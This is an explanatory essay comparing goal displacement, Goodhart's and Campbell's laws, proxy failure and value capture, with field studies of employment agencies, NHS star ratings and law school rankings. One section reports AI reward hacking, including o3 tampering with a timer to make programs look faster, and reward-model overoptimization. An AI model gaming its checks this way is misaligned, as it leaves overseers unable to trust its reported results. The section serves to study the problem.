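Merton did not claim to have discovered goal displacement. John Stuart Mill observed in 1861 that people first want money for what it buys and then often want it for itself. In 1886 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt named a related process "heterogony of ends", in which acting on one purpose produces experiences that give rise to others. For example, a woman might take a teaching job to pay the rent, find that she loves it, and stay on after an inheritance removes the need. She has gained a new purpose, and nothing has gone wrong. Wundt's idea is broader than Merton's, since it also covers the astronomers who found new questions to ask once they had a telescope in orbit.

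The German sociologist Georg Simmel worked the idea out most fully in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). He thought that people pursuing a distant goal do best to concentrate on the next step as though it were the goal, and that they then lose sight of the final goal. Money is the extreme case, because its only use is to get something else, yet misers and greedy people treat it as the greatest good of all. Simmel's explanation does not depend on offices, rulebooks or discipline, and it accounts somewhat better than Merton's for why attachment moves from the aim to the method. Simmel also argued that technical means had come to dominate people's ends in modern life generally, which is close to what Ellul argued half a century later.

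In a footnote to the 1940 essay, Merton listed his predecessors. He named Wundt, and cited Weber for the paradox that actions often have results quite unlike their intentions. He also cited the sociologist Robert MacIver, who separated civilization, the apparatus of means, from culture, the things people value for their own sake, and noticed that the first can turn into the second. The political scientist Harold Lasswell had remarked on the human animal's "infinite capacity for making ends of his means". The psychologist Gordon Allport had studied how a motive outlives its original purpose, as when a retired sailor still longs for the sea. Merton said Allport had explained the psychology and he himself was adding the role of social structure.

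Lasswell also appears in Ellul's book, where the translator, Wilkinson, explains what Ellul meant by technique using Lasswell's definition: the practices by which people use resources to achieve values. Merton and Wilkinson drew on some of the same sources, as did Winner, who discusses Veblen and Weber at length.

So many versions of the idea were in circulation that Winner could have reached it without Merton. A peculiarity that two writers share and others lack would be better evidence of borrowing than a general likeness. It is clear that Merton borrowed from Burke, for example, because both explain trained incapacity with the same story about chickens and a bell.

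In his passages on reverse adaptation, Winner doesn't borrow Merton's examples, the word "displacement", or the argument that organizations instil more devotion to rules than they need. The closest match is two sentences about speed, where Winner says that speed makes sense as "an instrumental value" in some technical work but that people now admire it for its own sake. Merton had written of an instrumental value becoming a terminal one. The wording is close, but the phrase "instrumental value" was common in philosophy long before either of them wrote.

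The resemblance is also only partial, because reverse adaptation includes cases in which nobody has displaced a goal, such as that of a suburban resident who needs a car but may dislike it.

Winner most likely developed reverse adaptation from Ellul's work, and Ellul and Merton probably arrived at similar ideas separately. *Technique and Control* places Ellul firmly in Weber's tradition, and Merton's essay was a direct reply to Weber, so the two theories are indirectly related through Weber. No one has shown that reverse adaptation grew out of goal displacement.

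### What would settle the question

Winner's earlier writing could change this conclusion. His doctoral dissertation at Berkeley is the most promising source, because dissertations tend to cite more than the books made from them. If he discussed Merton's essay there and cut the reference later, the case for Merton as a source would be strong. "On Criticizing Technology", which Winner published in the journal *Public Policy* in 1972, and his chapter in La Porte's collection might also show whether he had the idea of reverse adaptation before he named it, and whom he was reading when he first wrote it down.

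These sources could prove a connection more easily than they could disprove one. A reference to Merton in a draft would show that Winner knew the essay, but without one, he could still have heard about it in a seminar or read it and forgotten. His copy of Ellul might help if he marked Merton's foreword.

An interview with Winner would be the easiest evidence to get, but also the least reliable. Few people can say where they first met an idea half a century ago, and asking Winner about Merton by name might prompt a memory he would not otherwise have had. It would be better to ask him first what he was reading when he thought of reverse adaptation, and to mention Merton only afterwards.

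## Goodhart's law and proxy optimization compared with goal displacement

Goodhart's law comes from a remark about central banks that the economist Charles Goodhart made two years before Winner's book came out. It concerns measures that stop working once people use them for control, and writers on organizations now often quote it alongside Merton. It differs from goal displacement and reverse adaptation because a measure's failure and a change in people's purposes can each happen without the other. The same example can still fit more than one of these ideas, and the College Board's tests could illustrate Goodhart's law as easily as reverse adaptation.

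### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which deposits are included, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, perhaps partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. But Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

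At a conference in Sydney that year he said this agreed with "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. McIntyre (2000) quotes a popular encyclopedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new types of assets. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer another kind that the official count leaves out. The count then falls, although people have as much money to spend as before.

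The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea while arguing that governments should test their social programs by experiment. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written twenty years before it was published, Campbell (1991) stressed that indicators were likely to change in validity once people based decisions on them. His best-known version, from the mid-1970s, holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. For example, a police force that delays recording burglaries until it has solved them distorts only its figures, but one that persuades a burglar to confess to crimes he did not commit also undermines justice.

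The second part of Campbell's law comes close to describing goal displacement, and one of his examples is a case of it. He wrote that when the American army in Vietnam began to judge its units by counts of enemy dead, it created a new goal of having bodies to count, which supplemented or replaced the older goal of controlling territory.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a guide to designing measures, the policy researcher Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and treats Goodhart's discovery as independent. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, six years before the Sydney conference. The observation is older than either law. Campbell cited a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, and research on productivity standards in government offices by Blau, who had been Merton's student. These citations document a link from the sociology of bureaucracy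 to Campbell's law, but no one has found a similar link for reverse adaptation.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. She was restating a line that the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which is a poor measure of any particular student once everyone expects students to get one.

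Dan Davies argued in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* (2026) that Strathern's version cannot be right. If a health service aims to reduce smallpox, the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox. Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that brought inflation targets to New Zealand, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. Davies thinks the law applies only to indirect measures, which people use because they have tended to correlate with something else. A reader replied that nobody can count all smallpox cases, only detected or reported ones, and that a health service could easily reduce those by testing fewer people. This is a good reply, but it supports Goodhart more than Strathern, because it shows that the smallpox count was an indirect measure. How badly such a measure fails depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it is meant to measure.

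### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to confuse. In each, a regulator, which can be anyone trying to control something, has a goal but cannot observe it directly, so it acts on a proxy.

The simplest mechanism, which they call regressional, does not require anyone to cheat. Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each applicant's score is the sum of two things:

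score = quality + error

The error might be luck with the questions. Let quality and error be independent, and let each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An applicant scores 3. This could be the result of high quality or good luck, and since the two vary equally, the best guess is that each contributed half. The applicant's expected quality is 1.5. The general rule is:

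expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

On a worse test with an error variance of 3, the same score implies an expected quality of 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.75. Part of the drop occurs because a score of 3 is more common on the noisier test. About 6.7 percent of applicants would reach it, compared with about 1.7 percent on the better test. An applicant in the top 1.7 percent on the worse test would need a score of about 4.2, which implies an expected quality of about 1.1.

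In this example, the applicant with the highest score is still the most likely to be the best, and a stricter cutoff still produces better employees on average. But the score overstates quality by more as it rises, by an average of 0.5 for someone who scores 1 and 1.5 for someone who scores 3. It is also a poor guide to differences among high scorers. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all applicants but only about 0.32 among the top 2 percent of scorers. Manheim compares this to basketball, in which taller people play better, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.

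Extremal failure occurs when strong selection pushes people into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so someone who knows only how measured wind relates to damage on ordinary days would badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The same can happen when a simple formula fits the observed cases well but is wrong outside them.

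Causal failure comes from the regulator's own action. Grades correlate with learning, but raising everyone's grades does not teach them anything. In a subtler case, the builders of a wind farm may know exactly how windy a valley is, but putting up enough turbines slows the wind.

In adversarial failure, other people act on the measure for their own ends. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for the effect of a bounty, a person's new goal equals the old goal plus the regulator's metric.

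This equation applies equally to a man who breeds cobras for the bounty and to one who has come to love handing in dead cobras. If the authorities withdrew the bounty, the first would stop and the second would carry on. Only the second has displaced a goal in Merton's sense. Manheim and Garrabrant also hold the regulator's goal fixed in all four variants, so they explain how a measure can stop serving a goal but not what happens when the regulator no longer wants that goal.

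### Rewarding the work that someone can count

A measure can also do harm while remaining perfectly accurate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) explains why firms very often pay fixed wages, although existing economic theory suggested that they should tie wages to results wherever they can measure them. In its model, a firm might pay fixed wages even when it has good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses.

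*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) models a principal, such as an employer, who asks an agent to do several tasks. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task and bears the cost of that effort. The principal cannot see the effort and has only noisy signals of it, so the contract can reward only the signals.

Suppose a town librarian lends books, which the town can count, and helps people find something they will enjoy, which it can't. She is willing to work eight hours a day for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends four hours on each task, as the town asked. Suppose also that neither task is much use alone, so the benefit to the town is the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other, or 4 × 4 = 16. The town then offers a bonus for each loan. She now earns more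 by lending than by helping readers, so she spends all her time lending. Even if the bonus persuades her to work nine hours, the benefit falls to 9 × 0 = 0, and the town would have done better to offer no bonus.

This result is so stark because an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other, which makes the tasks what economists call substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. If readers who get good advice are quicker to serve at the desk, lending and advising are partly complements, and a bonus for loans might encourage some of both. The harm therefore depends on how the tasks affect each other, which the people who set the bonus may not know. The librarian might also enjoy giving advice enough to give up some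 of the bonus.

The loan figures in this story are accurate, since every loan took place. The librarian's values haven't changed either. If the town cancelled the bonus, she would go back to spending four hours on each. She resembles the claims staff in Kerr's insurance company, who followed the pay rules without coming to believe in them.

### Systems trained on a score

Manheim and Garrabrant thought these failures mattered especially for AI, because they matter more the harder someone optimizes a proxy, and AI can optimize very hard. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a second system trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

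In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when developers optimize a language model too far against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgments. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a while and then fell.

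One of their methods was to draw many answers and keep the one that the imitation rated highest. For this they fitted the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

in which d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the language model would ordinarily give, α the early benefit and β the damage that builds up. The true score peaks at α ÷ 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, it reaches 2.5 at a distance of 5 and returns to zero at 10. Larger imitations, trained on more judgments, resisted the decline better.

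Random error like that in the job test cannot explain the decline, because in that test a higher score always implied higher expected quality. The language model had probably reached answers unlike any the imitation had learned to judge, which is extremal failure. The experiment also used a model in place of the public, so it does not show where the peak would be for real people.

By 2025 AI systems were writing and running programs, and some learned to exploit the checks on their work. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, reported that June that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer meant to show whether its program ran faster. After o3 cheated on one task, METR asked it ten times whether its approach adhered to the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

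Engineers call this reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) explains it with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, treating the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer. The paper does not claim to add to the economics, only to apply the model where the performance measure is unusually transparent. A designer can run a reward model on a million answers and see what it favors, whereas nobody can write down exactly what sways a manager's opinion of an employee. On this account, when designers' checks cover only part of what they want, they should expect a capable system to put its effort into whatever is checked.

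In Merton's account of goal displacement, officials first care about the organization's aims and then transfer that devotion to its rules. Proxy optimization of this kind is not goal displacement in that sense, because a system that developers train to raise a score may never have had the developers' purpose. The developers themselves fit Merton's account better if they come to care more about their system's ranking than about whether it helps anyone.

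### Proxy failure as a single phenomenon

Yohan John and three colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 that cases like these share a mechanism, which they called proxy failure. Whenever a regulator uses an imperfect proxy for its goal to reward or select agents, they argued, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. Their examples include teachers who teach to the test, rat-catchers paid per rat tail, the brain's dopamine signals and the tails of peacocks. In the last case, the peahen is the regulator, healthy chicks are the goal and a splendid tail is the proxy. Males that grow a splendid tail without being especially healthy will also attract mates, which makes the tail a less reliable sign of health.

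This account is useful because it shows that a proxy can fail without any dishonesty, or even any thought, so a critic who starts by looking for bad employees may be looking in the wrong place. John and his colleagues also say that the failure is often partial, so a peacock's tail or a test score can lose some of its meaning and still be informative.

But the peahen example also shows that the account leaves out awareness of goals. She presumably does not think about the health of her chicks when she looks at a tail. That goal belongs to the biologist's explanation of why peahens like tails, so she cannot forget it. People in organizations can say what they want, remember that they once wanted something else, and change their minds. A theory that covers both peahens and people has to do without these abilities, and Merton's question was about them. John and his colleagues may well be right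 that one pressure explains why proxies decay, but it would still matter whether the people using a decayed proxy know and mind that it has decayed.

### A library judged by its loans

A town might judge its public library by the number of loans per day, a sensible measure because people who borrowed more books used to read more. Over three years, loans might rise from 300 a day to 400, and a careful survey might then find that people in the town read no more than before.

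In a case of Goodhart's law, the library staff and the town may both have wanted more reading all along. The staff lent the volumes of a trilogy separately, put the films by the door, and shortened the loan period so that slow readers had to renew, which counted as another loan. Each step seemed harmless, and some may have been popular, but together they meant that the number of loans no longer tracked how much people read.

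In Merton's version, a library assistant tells a woman reading a novel that she must borrow it first and return it when she leaves. The rule began as a way of counting the use of the collection, but he has come to think that reading an unborrowed book is improper, and he keeps insisting on the rule after the council stops looking at the figures. Loans might track reading very well in this version, since nobody can read in the building without one, but the assistant has still displaced the goal.

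If Michels is the better guide, the director is the person to watch. She has seen the survey and understands it, but she leaves it out of the annual report because the loan figures win the library its budget and have made her reputation. She also opposes a plan for free bookshelves at the bus station because people who used them would borrow fewer books from her. She treats loans as a means, as the clerk who fears blame treats the deadline, but the ends are now the library's survival and her own position. The trustees are unlikely to stop her because they meet only four times a year and depend on her for their information.

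Winner would look at the town outside the library, where people have come over the years to use "reading" to mean borrowing. Teachers ask children how many books they have taken out, and a grandfather who rereads the same six novels at home does not count as a reader. When someone proposes an evening of reading aloud, a councillor sincerely asks how that would help reading when nobody would take a book home. The town has adjusted its goal to what its lending system can deliver. Its residents would not say that loans had diverged from reading, because they define reading by loans.

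The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar process in individuals, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a boy who loves stories about the sea might join a library's summer challenge that gives him a sticker for each loan, and by August be choosing the thinnest books. Unlike Merton's assistant, he has not been trained in discipline and is not following a rule. Someone else devised the stickers for the library's convenience, and he has adopted them as his own idea of what reading is for. Nguyen's main worry is that people stop working out for themselves what they care about.

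Value capture and reverse adaptation overlap, since a whole town could adopt a number as its value. But Winner's idea also covers means that measure nothing, such as cars and refrigerators, and value capture can happen without a large technical system. For example, the woman who walks for her health could start walking for the step count once she uses a step counter.

### Would they regret it?

All these people might produce the same 400 loans a day, so the figures can't be used to tell them apart. One test would be to show them the survey, explain that loans have gone up but reading has not, and ask whether they regret what they did to raise the loans.

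The staff in Goodhart's version should be dismayed and ask for a better measure. Manheim's 2016 essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* describes this reaction at *Forbes* magazine, which realized that its measure of wealth might be off. When a metric fails, people stop caring about it but still care about what it was supposed to measure. Merton's assistant should be unmoved, since he never thought he was lending books to increase reading. The director should mainly regret that someone carried out the survey. The councillor who speaks for Winner's town may not understand the question, and may suspect that the survey is faulty because it disagrees with the loan figures. The boy could react in either way. If he remembers the sea stories and feels that he has wasted his summer, the sticker chart has captured him only slightly.

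People who know which answer sounds good will say they regret it, so the test has to make them give something up. Suppose the council offers the library a reading group that would reduce its loans by about 20 a day but would probably get more people reading. Staff who want people to read more should accept. The assistant should resist even if no one is counting loans. The director should refuse while her budget depends on loans, and accept if the council guarantees the budget for the next five years. Making the offer both with and without the guarantee distinguishes someone protecting their job from someone devoted to a rule, as the written assurance to the clerk in the benefits office does.

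A reminder may also be enough to change someone's mind. Manheim describes what management researchers call strategy surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal itself. A manager who admits to having lost sight of the goal and changes course has made a factual mistake, like Burke's chickens. One who agrees that loans are not the same as reading but keeps chasing loans has changed in a way that information alone will not reverse. Someone running the test should check again after a few months, because managers can easily express regret during a presentation without changing what they do.

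The survey can also be wrong, since people may exaggerate how much they read or forget the magazine they read on the train. A librarian who trusts three years of careful records more than one questionnaire might have good reason to show no regret. We would then learn more about the questionnaire than about her. Whoever runs the test needs evidence that the people taking it have reason to believe.

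The problem is harder when the town never agreed on the purpose. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, a later version of his guide, lists unclear or conflicting goals among the main causes of failure and gives the example of a committee whose members want different things. Perhaps some trustees wanted more reading, while others wanted to give lonely people a reason to leave the house. The trustees who cared about company would have no reason to regret the films by the door. This is Perrow's difficulty again, and asking the trustees afterwards cannot reveal a shared purpose because they never agreed on one.

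People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. A town might discuss the matter at length and decide that watching a fine film at home is worth as much as reading a middling novel. Its residents would rightly feel no regret, so a lack of regret is only a sign that something may be wrong. It also helps to ask people what they gave up. The town that deliberated can describe what it lost by lending films in place of novels, but the councillor who doesn't see what reading aloud has to do with reading can't describe the loss.

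The test is not useful for current AI systems. METR's question to o3 was a version of it, and o3's answers showed that it could distinguish its method from the user's intentions. It had cheated anyway, and its verbal answers give no reason to think it would act differently next time. Developers need to know how a system behaves when cheating would work and nobody is likely to check.

### Remedies for different diagnoses

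If Goodhart's law explains the library's behavior, the town should improve its measures. Manheim discusses keeping measures secret, choosing among them at random, using several at once, and deciding only afterwards which to count. The council might tell the library that at the end of each year it will pick two measures from a list that includes loans, the reading survey, visits and conversations with regular readers. Staff who don't know which two will count have less reason to shorten the loan period. Manheim concedes that such methods sacrifice some fairness and transparency, since people reasonably want to know how others will judge them.

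Davies recommends having more measures than necessary, retiring them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than punish. He would rather avoid the problem by agreeing on a result and a budget and letting the staff decide how to use it, but he admits that few managers have staff they can trust completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests a simpler remedy for the librarian who abandoned her readers, which is to pay her a salary and no bonus.

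None of this would help with Merton's assistant. If the council replaced loans with visits, he might drop the loan rule and start insisting that everyone sign the visitors' book. More likely he would keep both rules. He needs to see what the rule was for. He could spend one afternoon a week with the reading group, or the library could let him waive the rule and have him explain later when and why he did. Someone who has held a rule sacred for twenty years may not respond to either.

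Some remedies for Goodhart's law would make the director more powerful. If she chooses the measures after the fact, she can choose whichever looks best. Manheim noted in the earlier version of his guide that managers who can apply metrics selectively may use them to justify decisions they have made on other grounds. Goodhart saw a related danger in central banking, where the authorities have an incentive to show that they have met their targets and may overlook manipulation to do so. To guard against the problem Michels described, the trustees need information that does not come through the director. Campbell wanted independent agencies to collect the data on social experiments, and he thought researchers should study how some countries manage to publish unemployment figures that hurt their governments. The town could pay an outside body to run the reading survey and publish the results even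 if they reflected badly on the library. Protecting the director's salary from a bad year would also help, since she would have less reason to hide poor results.

The library could stop giving the boy stickers, or ask him which story he liked best and why. Taking the chart down may be enough if he has not had it for long.

The town in Winner's version is the hardest to help, because the council would judge any new measure by how well it agreed with the loan figures. If an outside survey disagreed with them, the council would treat the survey as wrong. Rotating the staff would change nothing, since they think what everybody else thinks. The town needs some people who still read in other ways, and an occasion when the council has to listen to them. It could keep a reading room where nobody counts anything, or put the grandfather on the library committee. Bowdoin did something like this when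 it asked applicants' English teachers about the applicants' writing, which gave it a judgment independent of the College Board.

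## What field studies found when organizations were measured

The library and its staff were invented, so it was easy to say what each of them wanted. Researchers who study real organizations have to infer people's motives from their behavior. The most revealing behavior often comes just after someone introduces or changes a measure.

### Counting interviews

Blau (1955), in *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, observed and talked with staff at two government agencies. One was a state employment agency, whose interviewers matched job seekers with openings that employers had reported. At first the agency judged its interviewers mainly by how many interviews they held. An interviewer could raise the number by keeping conversations short but got no credit for time spent searching the files for a suitable job, even though the agency's purpose was to get people into work.

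A new head of department then introduced eight performance indices, including the number of clients an interviewer referred to jobs, the number employers hired, and ratios such as hires per interview. Rushing now hurt an interviewer's record, so the staff put more effort into finding people jobs. But some began to hide the slips describing new jobs to keep them for their own clients, so a better-suited client of another interviewer might never hear of the opening.

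Two sections of the agency did the same work under the same indices but reacted differently. In one, interviewers competed for job openings, and those who competed hardest had the best figures. In the other, interviewers shared openings, and the section as a whole was more productive. Its supervisor gave the figures less weight when rating staff, its members had more secure jobs, and most of them had trained in a kind of counselling that put the client first. With only two sections to compare, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

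Blau mostly found interviewers who followed whatever the agency measured, as Kerr's claims staff did. This fits Goodhart's law better than Merton's theory, under which some interviewers should have grown attached to the interview count and kept rushing after it stopped mattering. The study is only weak evidence against Merton, though, because he was describing officials who had spent whole careers under one set of rules.

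Blau also saw a benefit in performance records. He argued in *Formal Organization* that such impersonal controls tend to reverse the flow of interaction between superiors and subordinates. A supervisor who can read the figures has less need to stand over subordinates and give orders, so they are more likely to come to the supervisor for advice.

### Star ratings for English hospitals

The English health service later tried something similar on a much larger scale. From 2001 the government rated each NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) from zero to three stars every year. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key targets counted most. The government published the ratings, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and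 compared it to Soviet central planning.

Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000, but after the target began to affect their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent.

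Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland provided a comparison because they did not publish star ratings or punish managers for missing targets. In March 2003 hardly anyone in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The proportion was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Funding and performance goals remained broadly similar in England and Wales, according to a London School of Economics account of Bevan's research. The different systems of reward and punishment are therefore a plausible explanation for the gap.

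Some of the reported improvement was false. The health service's inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls should fall smoothly as response times get longer, but in these trusts it jumped at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had recorded responses that took eight to nine minutes as slightly faster. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

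Other tactics changed what happened to patients. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One trust met a target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting their trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Another hospital saw new eye patients on time by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result over two years, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of work that has no target.

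Bevan and Hood sorted managers and professionals into four types. The worst, "rational maniacs", do not share the system's goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood feared that honest managers would become gamers once they saw that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

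By this definition, reactive gamers have not displaced any goal. They still want patients to get better, and they also want to keep their jobs. The study provides strong evidence of Goodhart's law but little evidence about whether anyone had come to value the four-hour target for its own sake.

### Did patients benefit?

Striking failures, such as a patient dying in an ambulance outside a hospital, probably get more attention than quiet successes, such as an honestly shortened waiting list. Bevan and Hood acknowledged that evidence of gaming had mostly come to light haphazardly, from inquiries and anecdotes. Relying on such evidence could also miss gaming that nobody looked into, so the best evidence comes from people who checked organizations without waiting for a scandal.

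In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Other estimates of gaming were as high as a third, the share of ambulance trusts that seemed to have altered their times. Gaming is a serious problem, but false records are unlikely to explain the whole difference between England and Wales, because most hospitals would have had to hide a large share of the patients on their lists.

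Rounding down response times could raise an ambulance trust's recorded share of urgent calls reached within eight minutes from 40 percent to 70 percent only if nearly a third of all its urgent calls took between eight and nine minutes. Some trusts may also have reclassified calls, but much of the improvement was probably real.

Patient surveys suggest that accident and emergency departments improved by less than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, 69 percent of patients said they had spent less than four hours there, and in 2004–05, 77 percent said so. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they have little reason to misjudge it differently from one year to the next, so the eight-point rise is probably genuine. It is less than half the improvement in the hospitals' own figures over roughly the same period.

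In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye examined whether the four-hour target improved patients' health. They used the cluster of patients who left emergency departments just before four hours to estimate how long those patients would have stayed without the target. They concluded that it shortened the affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14 percent. The target also distorted medical decisions, as doctors admitted more patients to hospital wards partly because admission ended the measured wait.

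The target worked this well partly because time matters so much in an emergency that even staff who cared only about meeting it did some of what patients needed. Star ratings were less informative about the quality of care in general. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

Targets can also lose their benefits as people adapt to them. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how ambulance services later sent several vehicles to the same call so that one would arrive within eight minutes. A quarter of the vehicles they sent turned back before arriving. Some less urgent patients, for whom there was no target, waited several hours.

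### Law schools and their rank

Deans of American law schools had more trouble explaining the purpose of the annual ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* than hospital managers had explaining the four-hour target. The ranking combined several measures into a single number. Reputation counted for 40 percent, the test scores and grades of new students and the school's acceptance rate for 25 percent, graduates' jobs for 20 percent, and money and other resources for 15 percent. No government required the ranking, but applicants and employers read it.

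The American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred law school administrators, professors and staff for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They described two ways in which a ranking changes what it measures. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people treat the rank as true and so make it truer. Strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, and judges and lawyers who know little about a school rate its reputation partly by its previous rank. The second is commensuration, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount. For example, the ranking places a school that trains lawyers for its own region and one that trains future law professors on the same scale, one lower and one higher.

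Data on law schools from 1996 to 2003 support the first mechanism. A school's rank significantly affected where applicants went and the school's admissions decisions, and both in turn affected its rank the next year. Small differences between schools, some due to chance, could grow into large ones.

According to Espeland and Sauder, schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programs, which the magazine did not count at the time. Career offices spent more effort tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, and some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for a while. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened their rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted as much as one in a law firm. But Sauder said in an interview published by GSRA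 (2016) that schools kept finding ways around each improvement, which he called "a continual game".

Law schools provide better evidence of goal displacement than hospitals do, because the ranking also affected how people thought about their work. In a later paper, *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had not ignored the magazine when many of their staff thought the ranking was badly made. They argued that administrators had internalized the ranking because it made them anxious and because trying to manipulate it got them more involved with it, so that even its critics began to think in its terms. This resembles value capture, except that the people involved often knew that the ranking poorly reflected what they valued.

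Fear for their jobs could make deans, like the clerk in the benefits office, behave much as shame would. Interviews are useful because people can report feeling ashamed of a rank they do not respect, but they cannot easily separate that shame from worry about the consequences.

A partial test came in November 2022, when the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving the magazine their data. They complained that the formula discouraged schools from helping poorer students and those who wanted public interest jobs. Dozens of other schools followed, so their leaders had evidently not forgotten what they thought a law school was for. But Yale and Harvard had the least to lose, and the magazine kept ranking all the schools using public data.

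### Changing goals without a metric

Organizations also change their goals when nobody measures their performance. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick described how the Tennessee Valley Authority changed its goals to win local support. The federal government had created the authority in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and improve life in a poor farming region, and many local interests distrusted it. Its leaders promised to work through existing institutions, and handed much of the agricultural program to the extension services of the state agricultural colleges. These services were close to the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers.

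Selznick called this cooptation, in which an organization that feels threatened brings outsiders into its decisions to protect itself and then has to share power with them. The authority's agricultural staff came to defend their new partners' interests. They opposed a federal agency that helped poor farmers, and the authority gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Black farmers and colleges got little from the program. In return, the authority gained allies for its electricity business, which had powerful enemies.

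This case fits Michels's account better than Merton's, because leaders adjusted the organization's policy to help it survive. It is less clear that they displaced a goal, since if public power mattered most to them, they may have deliberately sacrificed the agricultural program to protect it. Selznick's case for displacement is stronger for the agricultural staff, who had no power program to protect and still came to share their partners' outlook.

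The polio foundation is a clearer example of goal succession, since its original goal was within reach. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), after the Salk vaccine had come into use. He raised the problem of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion when their job is done, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*.

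The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, at first avoided the question. During the 1957 fundraising campaign, a newspaper in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive quoted him as saying that the foundation was investigating "possible courses of future action". He added that saying it had already reached its goal would distort the facts, since at least 80,000 polio patients still needed help. The following year he announced new work on arthritis and birth defects. A newspaper column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960) records that by January 1960 the foundation had opened its first birth defects study center, in Columbus, Ohio.

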